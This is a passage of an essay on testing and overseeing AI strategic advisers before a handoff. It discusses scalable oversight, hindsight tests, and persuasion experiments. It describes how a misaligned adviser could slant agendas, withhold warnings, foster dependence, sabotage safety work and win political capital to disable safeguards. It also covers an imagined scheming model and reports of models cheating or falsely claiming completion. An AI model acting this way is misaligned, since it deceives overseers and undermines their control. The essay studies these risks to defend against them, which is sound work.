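Carlsmith therefore wants researchers to study how AIs behave as tasks become harder to check. If people can evaluate physics problems at difficulty levels 1 and 2 but not at level 3, they can train an AI on level 1 and test it on level 2. Good results would be evidence, though not proof, that it would also do well on level 3. Greenblatt would like to graph how an AI's behaviour on unchecked work depends on the quality of the oversight it received in training. For strategy, the levels might be an office budget, a product launch and an arms treaty. But besides being harder, a treaty involves an opponent who studies the agreement for ways to cheat, so success at the lower levels may reveal little about how well the AI would do on a treaty.

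*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) is more pessimistic than Carlsmith. It argues that AIs doing alignment research could produce "compelling but catastrophically misleading safety assessments" even if they aren't scheming, and that people might then deploy a misaligned AI by mistake. It attributes this risk to what it calls hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks, which have no clear criteria for success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed.

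One such task is deciding what to measure. Researchers can't safely give a very capable AI the chance to do serious harm and see what it does, so they measure stand-ins such as honesty, and somebody has to judge how good those stand-ins are. Bowkis and colleagues also include steering a body of research, which means deciding which directions to pursue, how to divide resources among them, and whether the research as a whole is broad enough. A laboratory might ask an AI adviser about this kind of strategic decision.

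Bowkis and colleagues' argument depends on the errors being systematic. Random errors largely cancel out when enough people check, as with the twenty independent checkers. If everyone makes the same mistake, more checking increases confidence without correcting it. They argue that this danger exists but don't measure it, so the size of the problem remains unknown. Their argument is still a good reason to doubt that a laboratory could make up for weak judgement by adding more AI reviewers.

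The stakes also differ from those in ordinary AI research. Carlsmith points out that a company can try again if flattery or cheating spoils a training run, but may not get a second chance if the safety case for a dangerous model is flawed. The same is true of flawed advice on whether to train that model.

### Experiments on overseeing stronger models

"Scalable oversight" means using AIs to help people evaluate work that is too hard or too long for them to judge alone. Carlsmith describes several methods. People can split a task into small pieces and check each one. They can write down the principles they judge by and have AIs apply them. They can evaluate a few pieces of work very thoroughly, then train an AI to imitate those evaluations using fewer resources. They can also have AIs debate before a human judge, and later train an AI to imitate the judge's decisions.

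Debate between two AIs ought to suit strategy, because it is often easier to see that an objection is sound than to think of it. A board that knows little about chip monitoring might still notice that one AI can't answer when the other asks how inspectors would find a hidden data centre. But the board can only judge the points that come up, so if neither AI thinks of the decisive consideration, the board may reach the wrong verdict even after a thorough debate.

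Researchers can test debate on questions whose answers they know. One AI argues for the true answer, another argues for a false one, and a judge who doesn't know the answer picks a side. Researchers should also measure how well the judge does after simply asking one AI for its opinion, since debate is worthwhile only if it does better than that. The test can't be scored without a known answer, so nobody can run it on the question of whether to pause in 2027. Even if debate did extremely well in these tests, people would still have to assume that it works as well on that question.

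Carlsmith isn't sure how far these methods can go. He doubts that a huge team of average crowd workers could evaluate new research in string theory (a highly mathematical branch of physics), even if they split up the task and listened to AIs debate it. He notes that, for now, people only need to evaluate work at the level of the best human experts. But a laboratory's board may be further from expert level in geopolitics or computer security than its researchers are in their own field.

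AIs' work is easiest to oversee when it can be scored. In August 2026 Anthropic reported an experiment in which AI agents tried to correct ten kinds of alignment failure in language models. The researchers scored each of the agents' methods by how much it closed the gap between the model's original safety score and a perfect score. For deception, the best method raised the safety scores without making the model less capable, and did better than ideas from experienced human researchers.

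The best method against deception also held up in a multi-turn audit and on a model 4.5 times larger, which is evidence that the agents hadn't just found a way to exploit the benchmark. Nobody knew the best solution in advance, so the experiment shows that people can check AI work without an answer key if they have several good measurements of success. Strategic advice can't be tested in the same way, because a government can't sign a treaty with a small country, see whether it works, and then repeat the test with a larger one.

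Researchers can partly make up for the lack of known answers by planting errors. Carlsmith suggests putting subtle mistakes into conceptual work, finding people who miss them, and testing whether an oversight method helps those people find them. This could work for strategy because researchers need to know where the mistake is, but not what the right decision is. They could take fifty plans for managing a pause, plant a mistake in each, and compare how many mistakes people find with and without AI help. They would also have to count false alarms, since an AI that objects to everything would flag every planted mistake.

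The test could still miss the worst errors. People can only plant mistakes that they understand, but a strategic plan may fail because of something that neither its author nor its checkers imagined. Planted mistakes also tend to be local, such as a wrong figure or a clause that contradicts another, whereas a real plan can be consistent throughout and still depend on a false assumption about what a rival wants.

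Carlsmith also proposes testing oversight methods in a simulated civilisation. Researchers could ask an AI what a certain policy would do there, use an oversight method to judge the answer, and then run the simulation to see what the policy does. Lee and colleagues did an early version of this for forecasts by replaying the strategy game Freeciv. However, an oversight method might do well in a simulation because the simulated rulers are simpler than real ones, or because people find it easy to be impartial about a country that doesn't exist.

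### Tests in hindsight

Another way to test an AI on questions with known answers is to train it on data with a very early cut-off, as Greenblatt suggests. If the cut-off were 2005, researchers could ask the AI what banking regulators should worry about, which technologies a telephone company should invest in, or how a government should prepare for a pandemic, and then compare its advice with what happened over the next twenty years.

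Such a test would resemble real strategic advice more than most benchmarks do, because its questions are important and messy, and the answers depend on how people and institutions behave. But it could mislead in several ways.

The AI might still learn about later events. A single misdated document could reveal the 2008 financial crisis, and developers who train the AI partly on a newer model's output could pass on later knowledge without noticing. Far less digital text existed in 2005 than exists now, so a model trained only on that text might also be too weak to be a good guide to the adviser a laboratory would actually use. Carlsmith notes that a separate training run would also be much more expensive than testing ordinary models on events after their normal cut-off.

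The graders know how history turned out, so they will tend to favour advice that predicted it. But an adviser that gave a banking crisis a 20% chance and recommended cheap precautions may have shown better judgement than one that was certain of a crisis for bad reasons. If the AI advises regulators to limit mortgage lending in 2005, the graders also can't see what that would have achieved.

Twenty years also contain less evidence than they seem to. One financial crisis affects hundreds of questions about banks, jobs, elections and trade, and an adviser that foresees it will look good on all of them. Suppose the 384 questions from the forecasting example fall into groups of twenty that depend on the same event, and the differences between two advisers' scores have a correlation of 0.3 within each group. The 384 questions then carry about as much information as 57 independent ones. (The grouping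 and the correlation are invented.)

Greenblatt thinks that good strategic decisions are harder to test on historical examples than research ability is, but he suggests using the past to test ways of thinking. People disagree about whether to start from base rates or from theories of cause and effect, and the record rarely settles the argument because few people on either side made many predictions at the time. An AI could apply both approaches to the same information from the past and show what each would have predicted. This could help a laboratory decide which kind of reasoning to trust, even on a question that nobody can check, but only if the approach that worked on past events also suits a world in which AIs do much of the research.

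### Rediscovering unpublished work

An early cut-off is unnecessary if the answers have never been public. Greenblatt points out that MIRI and the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group concerned with conflict and extreme suffering, both have unpublished research. Some of it may resemble the hardest work people would want AIs to do. Researchers could give an AI the same starting questions and see whether it reproduces or improves on the findings.

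This mostly prevents leaked answers, although staff may have hinted at their conclusions in talks, or friends may have published similar ideas. A more serious problem is that nobody knows how good the unpublished work is. In physics, other researchers would have tried to confirm it. In a conceptual field, an AI that disagrees with MIRI may be wrong or may have found a mistake in MIRI's work, and the natural judges are the MIRI researchers whose work is in question. Kirgis and colleagues' small study has the same weakness, because the original authors judged the AI agents' work, even though machine learning is far more empirical.

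Rediscovery would also test research more than strategy. An AI might develop a sound theory of how two AI systems could threaten each other, yet be unable to work out how to persuade two governments to prevent this. A closer test of strategic advice would use past confidential decisions, such as whether a laboratory should release a model. The AI would receive the information the executives had at the time and write its own recommendation. Comparing the recommendation with the minutes would show whether the AI had raised the considerations that experienced people thought important, and perhaps some that they had missed. The comparison would not show whether the executives had decided correctly.

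Greenblatt also suggests using forecasting as a stand-in for strategy. Developers would take an AI they had never trained on forecasts, give it a huge amount of computing power, and ask it to forecast as well as it could. To succeed, it would have to decide how to study the problem, perhaps train a copy of itself for the task, and combine many uncertain results, which are all things a strategist needs to do. People could eventually score the forecasts against what happened, even if they couldn't judge the AI's method.

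The test works only while forecasting is new to the AI. If developers have trained it on thousands of past questions, as companies that sell forecasts have reason to do, a good score shows that it has learned to forecast but is much weaker evidence that it can handle unfamiliar problems. Laboratories that want to use the test would have to keep at least one capable model away from such training. That model would be worse at forecasting, which is the most useful kind of strategic advice that people can already check.

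If no test of the AIs' strategic judgement is good enough, Greenblatt would choose a partial handoff, with people keeping the strategic decisions for a time. He sees this as a drawback, because people are slow and competitors may not wait for them. Meanwhile, the AIs could look for a better test. That task is narrower, and people might find its results easier to check.

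## Whether a misaligned adviser can still be useful

Honest mistakes in strategic advice are already hard to catch, and an adviser with aims of its own can also choose which mistakes its readers make. Most of its advice may still be good, because an AI that wants influence needs people to keep listening to it. To benefit, readers would have to use the good advice without also following the advice that serves the AI.

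### Advice as a route to power

Suppose the head of a laboratory asks an AI each morning what needs her attention. The AI wants its successor to share its aims, and a planned review of how the laboratory trains successors would get in the way. Without lying to her, the AI can fill her day with real issues, such as a security problem, a dispute with a regulator and a competitor's launch, so that she never gets round to the review.

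The AI can also withhold a warning. If it notices a gap in the laboratory's monitoring and says nothing, it can later claim that it missed the gap. People could refute this only by proving that it had noticed.

A misaligned adviser can also favour plans that leave people more dependent on it. For example, it might recommend that AIs rather than engineers run a safety review, and give sensible reasons. After fifty such choices, few people at the laboratory could do the work themselves. In the mathematical model in *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (Liu and Sinchaisri, 2026), an adviser that can't slant its recommendations may work on gaining its client's trust instead. The more the client trusts it, the less a second opinion affects her decision.

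Greenblatt and Larsen's roadmap ranks the dangerous things a misaligned AI might do before a handoff. They worry most about tampering with future models, followed in order by sabotaging safety work, gaining political capital, and escaping from the laboratory. They reason that each generation of AIs will help to train and oversee the next, so an AI that wants lasting influence should try to control the models in the largest data centres rather than escape and leave most of that computing power behind.

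Sabotage ranks high because laboratories are counting on AI labour to solve alignment. If AIs sabotage this work without being noticed, a laboratory might hand control to systems that have tricked it into thinking they are aligned. Even if it is not fooled, it might have to gamble on AIs without good evidence that they can be trusted.

Political capital matters because an AI that effectively controls a company's politics can get people to turn off its safeguards. Greenblatt and Larsen compare this to a rogue deployment the size of the company. They rank it below sabotage only because they guess AIs would find it somewhat harder.

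It may be easier for a misaligned AI to sabotage safety work and gain influence at the same time if it is a strategic adviser, because that job already involves influencing the company's leaders. Advice about safeguards is also safety work, so a single slanted memo can do both.

### Differential sabotage

Carlsmith uses the term "differential sabotage" for the worry that power-seeking AIs would deliberately do worse on safety work than on other work, such as making AI more capable, because they don't want people to succeed at safety. Evaluation can also fail without deliberate sabotage. For example, an AI may have learned to flatter its readers, but it will probably do so on many subjects, while a saboteur picks the subjects that matter to it. The two problems are related because people who are bad at evaluating work are also bad at noticing sabotage.

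If AIs gave poor answers wherever answers are hard to check, businesses would suffer too, and companies would spend heavily to fix the problem. Carlsmith finds some comfort in this, but less if the AIs are scheming, because they could sabotage safety work while doing other work well. A laboratory therefore can't infer from a model's excellent commercial advice that its advice about safeguards is honest.

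Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* describes an imaginary model of this kind, set in March 2028. The model has automated software engineering and wants to seize power, but knows it has no good chance of succeeding. Most of the time it does what people ask, but it occasionally and subtly sabotages work on alignment or interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model), where bad work is hard to recognise. It never attempts a takeover. The laboratory doesn't learn that the model is misaligned, deploys a more capable successor in December, and eventually loses control.

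Sabotage is easier to notice in code, because people can run the code. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* cites tests in which developers gave models impossible programming tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time, and in 29% of samples GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished. The developers could count these cases because they knew no honest solution existed.

People rarely have such knowledge about a strategic question. Reasonable experts disagree about whether to pause, so a saboteur's recommendation looks like one more opinion. If the adviser leaves out a warning, people have nothing to inspect.

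Even a well-hidden error doesn't prove bad intent. Training an AI to win human approval removes the mistakes that reviewers notice, so most of the remaining mistakes are ones they are likely to miss. An honest adviser may therefore make mistakes in the same places as a saboteur.

Suppose an adviser slants five of the 200 pieces of work it does in a year, and the laboratory checks one piece in ten at random. The numbers in this example are invented, and the calculation assumes that the checks are independent. If checkers recognise 90% of the slanted pieces they see, as they might with code, they have a 38% chance of catching at least one. If they recognise only 25%, as they might with strategy, the chance is 12%. If all five pieces concern safeguards and the laboratory checks everything on that subject, the chance rises to 76%, even at the 25% recognition rate. So if laboratories suspect differential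 sabotage, in which an adviser slants safety work more than other work, they should concentrate their checking on safety work.

Carlsmith considers trying to get safe, expert-level alignment research even from scheming AIs. He calls this "quite scary" and thinks it probably requires strong ways of evaluating the research itself. If the same is true of advice, a scheming adviser can be quite useful for finding flaws that engineers can confirm, but people should not rely on it to judge whether the lab's whole plan is sound.

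### AI against debate champions and canvassers

Overseers who can't test a piece of advice may judge it by how convincing it is. Greenblatt and Larsen expect the risk of AIs winning over people outside the laboratory to be small at first, because AIs will start out poor at persuasion. The latest evidence suggests that AIs are already very persuasive, at least in writing.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human persuader, and rated it again. The researchers didn't tell them which it was. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. The researchers measured persuasion against a control group that chatted with an AI about something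 unrelated to politics.

All the debaters had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the proposals, spent about eight paid hours on research, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The canvassers came from a British fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 such conversations.

| Human persuaders | Shift in opinion they produced (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
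|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary participants | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The researchers then coached 43 of the debaters for about eight hours with a tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have said in their place. AI still beat them by 4.1 points, and their improvement was so small that it could have been due to chance. Of the people who initially opposed a proposal, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% for the different groups of human persuaders.

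In the fourth experiment, participants could give some or all of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control group, canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity increased the average gift by 6.6 pence, and AI increased it by 21.3 pence.

AI's persuasive advantage seems to come from how much it can say. The debaters took a minute and a half to write a reply of about 54 words, while AI wrote 294 words almost instantly. When the researchers limited AI to human length and speed, it only tied with the coached debaters. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted persuasion well, and better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants were also poor at noticing falsehoods. The share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no correlation (0.05) with whether participants felt the persuader had lied or made things up.

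This is a problem for overseers who judge advice by how convincing it sounds. Suppose the head of a laboratory hears an AI argue for a launch and her head of safety argue against it, and she sides with whoever is more convincing. She has reason to expect, from the experiments, that the AI will win even when it is wrong.

Unlike the participants, she knows the subject, has staff who can check claims, and has far more at stake than £1. AI's lead was somewhat smaller among people who knew more about the issue (5.4 points) than among those who knew less (7.0). The researchers had also told the AIs what to argue for, so the experiments tested how well AIs can persuade but didn't test whether they would push aims of their own.

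The effects also faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. This is less reassuring when an adviser talks to executives every day, or when an executive needs to stay convinced only until she approves a launch.

The AI's tie with champion debaters under human limits on length and speed suggests a simple precaution. A laboratory could limit its adviser's memos to a page and a handful of claims, and have staff check each claim before the decision-maker reads it. The experiment limited length and speed together, so it doesn't show which matters more. An AI held to human limits is still that persuasive, but people would have time to check what it says.

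### Asking several advisers

A laboratory could ask several AIs, preferably from different companies, and compare their answers. This helps much less if the AIs make the same errors. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* warns that AI work may be more correlated than human work because the systems share weights, data and training methods.

Training models differently also helps against sabotage. Redwood Research suggests that laboratories should change major elements of training, such as the data, from one model to the next, so that successive misaligned models are less likely to share goals. The same reasoning applies to models that advise at the same time, because models with different goals have less reason to cover for each other.

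An adviser may also be able to predict the second opinion. Liu and Sinchaisri model an adviser whose client sometimes also consults a widely available AI. The adviser can ask that AI the same question beforehand and adjust its own recommendation to offset the answer. Suppose the adviser wants a six-month pause and has found that the other AI recommends ten months. The client has no view of her own and gives both equal weight. If she never consults the other AI, the adviser recommends six months. If she always does, it recommends two, and she still ends up at six months, the average of two and ten.

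The adviser does worst when it can't tell whether she will consult the other AI. If she does so two times in three, the adviser's best recommendation is about 4.7 months. She then chooses 4.7 months when she doesn't consult the other AI and 7.3 when she does, so the adviser misses its target by 1.3 months either way.

The client in this model never suspects that anyone is slanting the advice, though a real executive might. Still, the result suggests that overseers should vary the timing of second opinions, or get them from someone whose answer the adviser can't look up, such as a human expert they consult in private.

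### Two advisers disagree about a pause

Suppose the head of a laboratory thinks a six-month pause is equally likely to be right or wrong. She asks two AIs, and one recommends the pause while the other recommends carrying on.

If each AI is right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, their opposing verdicts cancel out, and she still puts the chance that a pause is right at 50%. But she has learned that one of them is mistaken, and she can ask each to explain where the other goes wrong. Perhaps they disagree only about whether the laboratory's monitoring would catch a dangerous successor. The disagreement would then have led her from a question nobody could check to one her engineers can partly test.

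Now suppose training has made both AIs reluctant to recommend a pause, perhaps because they learned from people who build AI for a living. Each recommends a pause 60% of the time when one is needed and 5% of the time when it isn't. The table gives the probability that a pause is needed, using Bayes' rule and these invented numbers.

| What the AIs recommend | Independent errors, no bias | Shared bias against pausing |
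|---|---|---|
| Both recommend a pause | 94% | 99% |
| They disagree | 50% | 83% |
| Both recommend carrying on | 6% | 15% |

Because both AIs are biased against pausing, a recommendation to pause from either one is strong evidence for pausing. When the two disagree, she should therefore think that a pause is probably right, if she knows about the bias. If she doesn't know about it, she will give the two recommendations equal weight, and she will be too reassured whenever both AIs tell her to carry on.

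A bias that both AIs share can also distort a debate between them. For example, a laboratory might have decided to pause if the chance that its next model defeats the safeguards is above 3%. One AI might estimate that chance at 5% and the other at 1%. AI forecasters have tended to underestimate AI progress, so these estimates may both be too low. If the real figures are four times as high, they are 20% and 4%, and the laboratory should pause whichever AI is closer to the truth. Someone judging the debate could spend a week working out which AI argued better without discovering this, because neither would have mentioned the error they share.

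A decision-maker who suspects one of her AI advisers of scheming should give its recommendation less weight. But she can't assume that a scheming AI would oppose a pause in AI development. It might expect its successor to have different goals, and recommend a pause to avoid being replaced. Its advice could then be right even though it misstates its motives.

### Considerations, and who decides

Overseers could ask an adviser which considerations bear on a decision, rather than what to decide. They can then check each consideration and judge its importance themselves instead of relying on the AI to weigh the evidence.

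The adviser still chooses what to put on the list, so it can leave out the most important item or hide it among thirty others. Having several advisers helps more with lists than with verdicts, because a sound majority verdict from five AIs requires three of them to be right, while a single honest AI is enough to add a missing danger to the list. Limiting each AI to five items would make it harder for a hostile one to hide that danger among trivial ones. But people then have to weigh the items themselves, which is the part of a decision about a pause that they most wanted help with.

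Letting people make the final decision after they see competing advice protects them only if the advice is independent. If the head of safety and the head of research both prepare their arguments with the same AI, the chief executive may get that AI's advice from both of them. She would do better to write down her own view before reading anything, and to have at least one colleague work without the AI. This takes time, but it also helps the laboratory's staff stay able to judge such questions themselves.

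A laboratory can also separate the people who take the AI's advice from those who control its safeguards. An executive whom the AI has won over could then follow bad advice but couldn't turn off the monitoring. This addresses Greenblatt and Larsen's main fear about political capital, unless the executive is senior enough to overrule those who run the monitoring.

### Paying for honest help

These precautions all assume that the AI remains hostile. Redwood Research proposes changing its incentives by offering it a deal. The laboratory would donate money to a foundation that represents the AI's interests. In return, the AI would stop sabotaging work, reveal how it is misaligned, report security holes it knows about, and give good strategic advice.

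The proposal applies to early schemers, misaligned AIs with at most about a 1% chance of gaining significant control of the future. Such an AI can expect a more capable model to replace it soon. Without a deal, it gets what it wants only if a later AI takes over and cares about the earlier one's goals. It could try to shape its successor's goals, but it would have to do so secretly. It can't negotiate with an AI that doesn't exist yet, but people can offer it a deal now.

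Suppose an AI cares only about its expected share of the world's future resources and has a 1% chance of getting all of them. An offer of, say, 4% of those resources is better if the AI thinks there is more than a one in four chance that people will stay in control and keep their word. Many AIs might accept far less, such as one that wanted only its own comfort or cared mainly about animal welfare.

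Redwood Research sees credibility as the main obstacle. An AI isn't a legal person and can't sue a laboratory that breaks its promise. Because people sometimes train models on invented facts, it may also suspect that the offer is a trick. If it admits that it is misaligned, the laboratory could use that information against it, and by default the AI won't remember the conversation. A foundation with independent trustees would help, and so would prompt payment whenever people can immediately confirm that an AI has done its part. Redwood Research is tentatively optimistic that laboratories can solve the problem.

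Strategic advice is one of the harder things to buy from a misaligned AI because it is hard to check. Engineers can quickly confirm a security hole that the AI reports, but an AI paid on delivery for its advice could earn the money with a memo that only looks wise. Redwood Research would keep most of the payment in escrow until the world is stable and people have better tools for understanding what the AI was trying to do.

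Delaying the AI's reward could improve its advice. If the AI will be rewarded only if people are still in control later, it has a reason to help them stay in control, including in ways that nobody can check at the time. But the AI has to believe that it will be rewarded, and people can't be sure that it does. A laboratory that tries this should therefore keep checking the advice as if there were no deal.

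## How long a window would last and whether advice would be acted on

Questioning an AI adviser, checking its claims and bargaining with it all take time, and people have only until AI can take over. The length of this window depends on how much more capable AI must be to take over than to give useful advice, and on how fast AI improves.

### Three doublings

The best-known measure of AI progress is METR's time horizon. An AI with a four-hour horizon completes about half of the tasks that take people four hours. In January METR (2026) estimated that the horizon of the best models had doubled every 89 days since 2024. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives the other common figure, a doubling every four months, for METR's original chart.

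If a takeover requires a horizon eight times as long as useful advice does, the horizon must double three times to get from one to the other. That would take about nine months at 89 days per doubling, or a year at four months per doubling.

The eightfold gap is invented, and nobody has located either threshold on this scale. The pace also depends on which tasks METR includes. Its older set gave a doubling every 109 days since 2024, which would lengthen the window to almost eleven months. The horizon is also measured on software tasks, which are only a rough guide to how well an AI could advise or outmanoeuvre a president.

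### What the trend leaves out

Some doublings of an AI's time horizon are easier than others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the results of 26 AIs on 228 tasks. He found that AIs have almost as much trouble with tasks that take people two minutes as with tasks that take them 30 minutes. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. Outside that range, the relation between task length and difficulty is nearly regular, so doublings may be a fairer measure from here on. But a trend that includes models crossing the easy range may overstate how fast future progress will be.

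METR updated its measurements on 20 November. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America, the update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some abilities are still improving exponentially, but models are weaker at tasks that need judgement. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of their designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

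If judgement lags in this way, the window could be shorter than the trend suggests. Suppose that, at the measured pace, AI will give useful advice in three months and be able to take over in twelve, a window of nine months. If judgement improves at half that pace, useful advice will take six months and the window will shrink to six, provided that takeover depends on skills that are still improving at full speed.

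Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that METR's trend greatly overstates the length of real research tasks that AI can do. He relies partly on OpenAI's internal figures. OpenAI's November update, *Research acceleration*, estimates that agents' success rate on research tasks of two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October, and on tasks of four to eight hours from 13% to 35%. Success also varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that runs finished models.

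These figures suggest that AI is further from both thresholds than the chart implies, which would delay the window but not necessarily lengthen it. Naam also finds that the length of task OpenAI's agents can do reliably grew much more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of METR's trend predict. If he is right about the growth rate, the window would be longer as well as later.

### Progress that speeds up

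The example assumes a steady pace, but AI may speed up its own development. METR spent 11 weeks studying how much this has happened at Anthropic. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that benchmark scores for the company's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* puts METR's overall estimate of the speed-up at about 2 times, with a range from 1.3 to 3. METR attributes about 80% of the speed-up to Anthropic's use of its own AI.

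Outsiders can't fully check these conclusions. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the investigators found most informative, to avoid helping other AI developers. It also says that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations.

If time horizons also began to grow 1.9 times as fast, three four-month doublings would take a little over six months instead of twelve. The comparison is loose because METR measured the speed-up on a different index and at a single company, and the latest horizons may already reflect part of it.

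### Cotra's year and a laboratory's lead

Ajeya Cotra has estimated a similar period directly. The summary of Wiblin's interview with her (2026), *Ajeya Cotra on whether it's crazy that every AI company's safety plan*, says that a year or less may pass between the automation of AI research and uncontrollable superintelligence. In the interview itself, recorded in October 2025, she spoke less definitely of a window of 12 months, two years or six years. According to The Cognitive Revolution's *It's Crunch Time*, she wrote in March 2026 that she had underestimated AI capabilities, because predictions she had made in January were already starting to come true. Her admission suggests that the period will start sooner, but it is little evidence of how long the period will last.

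The window between useful advice and a possible takeover differs somewhat from Cotra's period. An AI could give valuable advice before it could automate AI research, which would lengthen the window. It might also be able to take over well before it became an uncontrollable superintelligence, which would shorten it.

Greenblatt and Larsen's roadmap assumes that the leading company is one to twelve months ahead, which limits how long it can stop before someone overtakes it. If it stops one month short of the takeover threshold with a three-month lead, it gains three months before a rival reaches the same point, and the rival may keep going. With a one-month lead, it gains only one month.

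Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project thinks that three months is nowhere near enough to solve alignment, even with help from expert-level AIs. In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, he says that misaligned AIs may hide their faults until it is too late, and that developers may have to halt and redo training several times. But deciding to stop is a much smaller job than solving alignment, so three months might be enough for an AI to convince a laboratory that it should stop.

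The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that Christiano now thinks AIs could take over within six to twelve months and wants a pause until alignment and security are much better. Christiano has defended the view that AI will be very useful before it is catastrophically dangerous. His new estimate is consistent with that view, but it leaves little time to use AI's help. Mowshowitz puts the chance of AI that can fully automate AI research in 2027 at somewhat under 50%.

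### Time lost before a decision

People first have to notice that AI has become capable enough to matter. Anthropic has set a threshold at the point where AI speeds up its research enough to make two years of progress in one. In August the company said it didn't believe its models had reached this point. On 5 November, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risks from the models of 15 July were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

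So 113 days passed between the date of those models and an independent judgement that they might have crossed a line. At one doubling every 89 days, that is enough time for more than one of the three doublings in the example. Experts were also slow to see the change. Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

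The advice threshold is probably harder to notice, because a company has no count of the bad decisions that AI advice prevented. It can measure how much of its code AIs write and review, which is one of the figures Cotra wants published at regular intervals.

Getting good advice out of the model also takes time. Cotra worries that AIs may be very good at AI research and bad at everything else, including safety work. People might then have six months' warning but no useful AI labour. Red tape also slows governments, and Cotra compares a regulator that is slow to adopt AI to someone chasing fast cars in a horse and buggy.

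Somebody then has to check the advice and reach a decision. Suppose a laboratory needs four months to notice that its AI has crossed the advice threshold, one month to elicit good advice, one to check it and two to decide. The table compares this eight-month delay with a delay of three months. (Both delays are invented, though the first four months resemble the Anthropic case.)

| Pace of progress | Three doublings take | Left after eight months | Left after three months |
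|---|---|---|---|
| 89 days a doubling | 8.8 months | 0.8 months | 5.8 months |
| 109 days a doubling | 10.7 months | 2.7 months | 7.7 months |
| Four months a doubling | 12 months | 4 months | 9 months |
| Four months, sped up 1.9 times | 6.3 months | None | 3.3 months |

In most rows, cutting the delay from eight months to three gains decision-makers more time than they would otherwise have had left. Much of this preparation can start before the window opens. A laboratory could test its models on old strategic decisions and decide who must check a memo and what evidence would make the laboratory stop. Forethought's *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* argues that laboratories and governments should see the potential of such tools as early as possible, so that they start investing and preparing. Cotra would also use this time to spread ideas that take years to become familiar, such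 as a treaty between the United States and China to slow AI progress.

Modest advice, such as a warning about a faulty monitor, involves much less delay.

### If people already know

One reader of Wei Dai's *Increasing AI Strategic Competence as a Safety Approach* objected that people already see the danger and lack only the ability to coordinate. If so, even good advice that arrives in time might change little. Whether AI advice could help them depends on what stops them from coordinating.

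Suppose two laboratories must each decide whether to pause or race. The table shows how one of them values the possible outcomes, in invented units.

| | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Pause** | 10 | 0 |
| **Race** | 8 | 4 |

If the laboratory thinks its rival will pause with probability p, it should pause when

**10p > 8p + 4(1 − p)**

which is true when p is above two-thirds. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after two hunters who can catch a stag together but only a hare alone. Both laboratories prefer a joint pause, yet both will race if each thinks the other is only 50% likely to pause. Advice that raises this figure to 75% changes what they do, even if it teaches neither of them anything about the danger of AI.

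Now suppose that racing while the rival pauses is worth 12 instead of 8. The laboratories are then in a prisoner's dilemma. Racing is better whatever the rival does, so reassurance about the rival no longer helps. Advice about the danger could still help if it persuades a laboratory that it would probably lose control of the AI it built by racing alone, which would lower the value of winning back to 8. Such advice won't help with a leader who accepts the risk and still values winning at 12.

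The objection is therefore strongest against advice that only repeats that AI is dangerous. An adviser could do more by finding terms both sides would accept and ways for each to check that the other is complying. But even a workable scheme may not be adopted. Kokotajlo thinks the United States and China could verify the slowdown described in *AI 2040*, because about 99% of the computing power that matters sits in large data centres that countries could declare. He estimates that the initial hardware would cost single-digit billions of dollars. His team still gives the plan, or something like it, only a 5–20% chance of happening.

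Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. Since Chinese progress relies largely on American progress, he expects that a slowdown in the United States would slow China too. If so, good advice to a single government could gain time before any treaty exists.

### Advisers that rivals can both trust

Another of Dai's readers suggested that a reasonably intelligent and impartial AI might find cooperative strategies to recommend to everyone. The reader wasn't sure such strategies exist, but thought a little sound advice might make the difference if all sides received it.

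In *Wise AI Advisors at the Hinge of History*, Goldhaber similarly imagines AI advisers that people trust, that deserve this trust because they reason well, and that have "shared epistemics", his term for a common foundation that lets different people and AIs trust one another's reasoning. If uncontrolled acceleration of AI progress is dangerous, he expects such advisers to recommend against it and people to act together on that advice.

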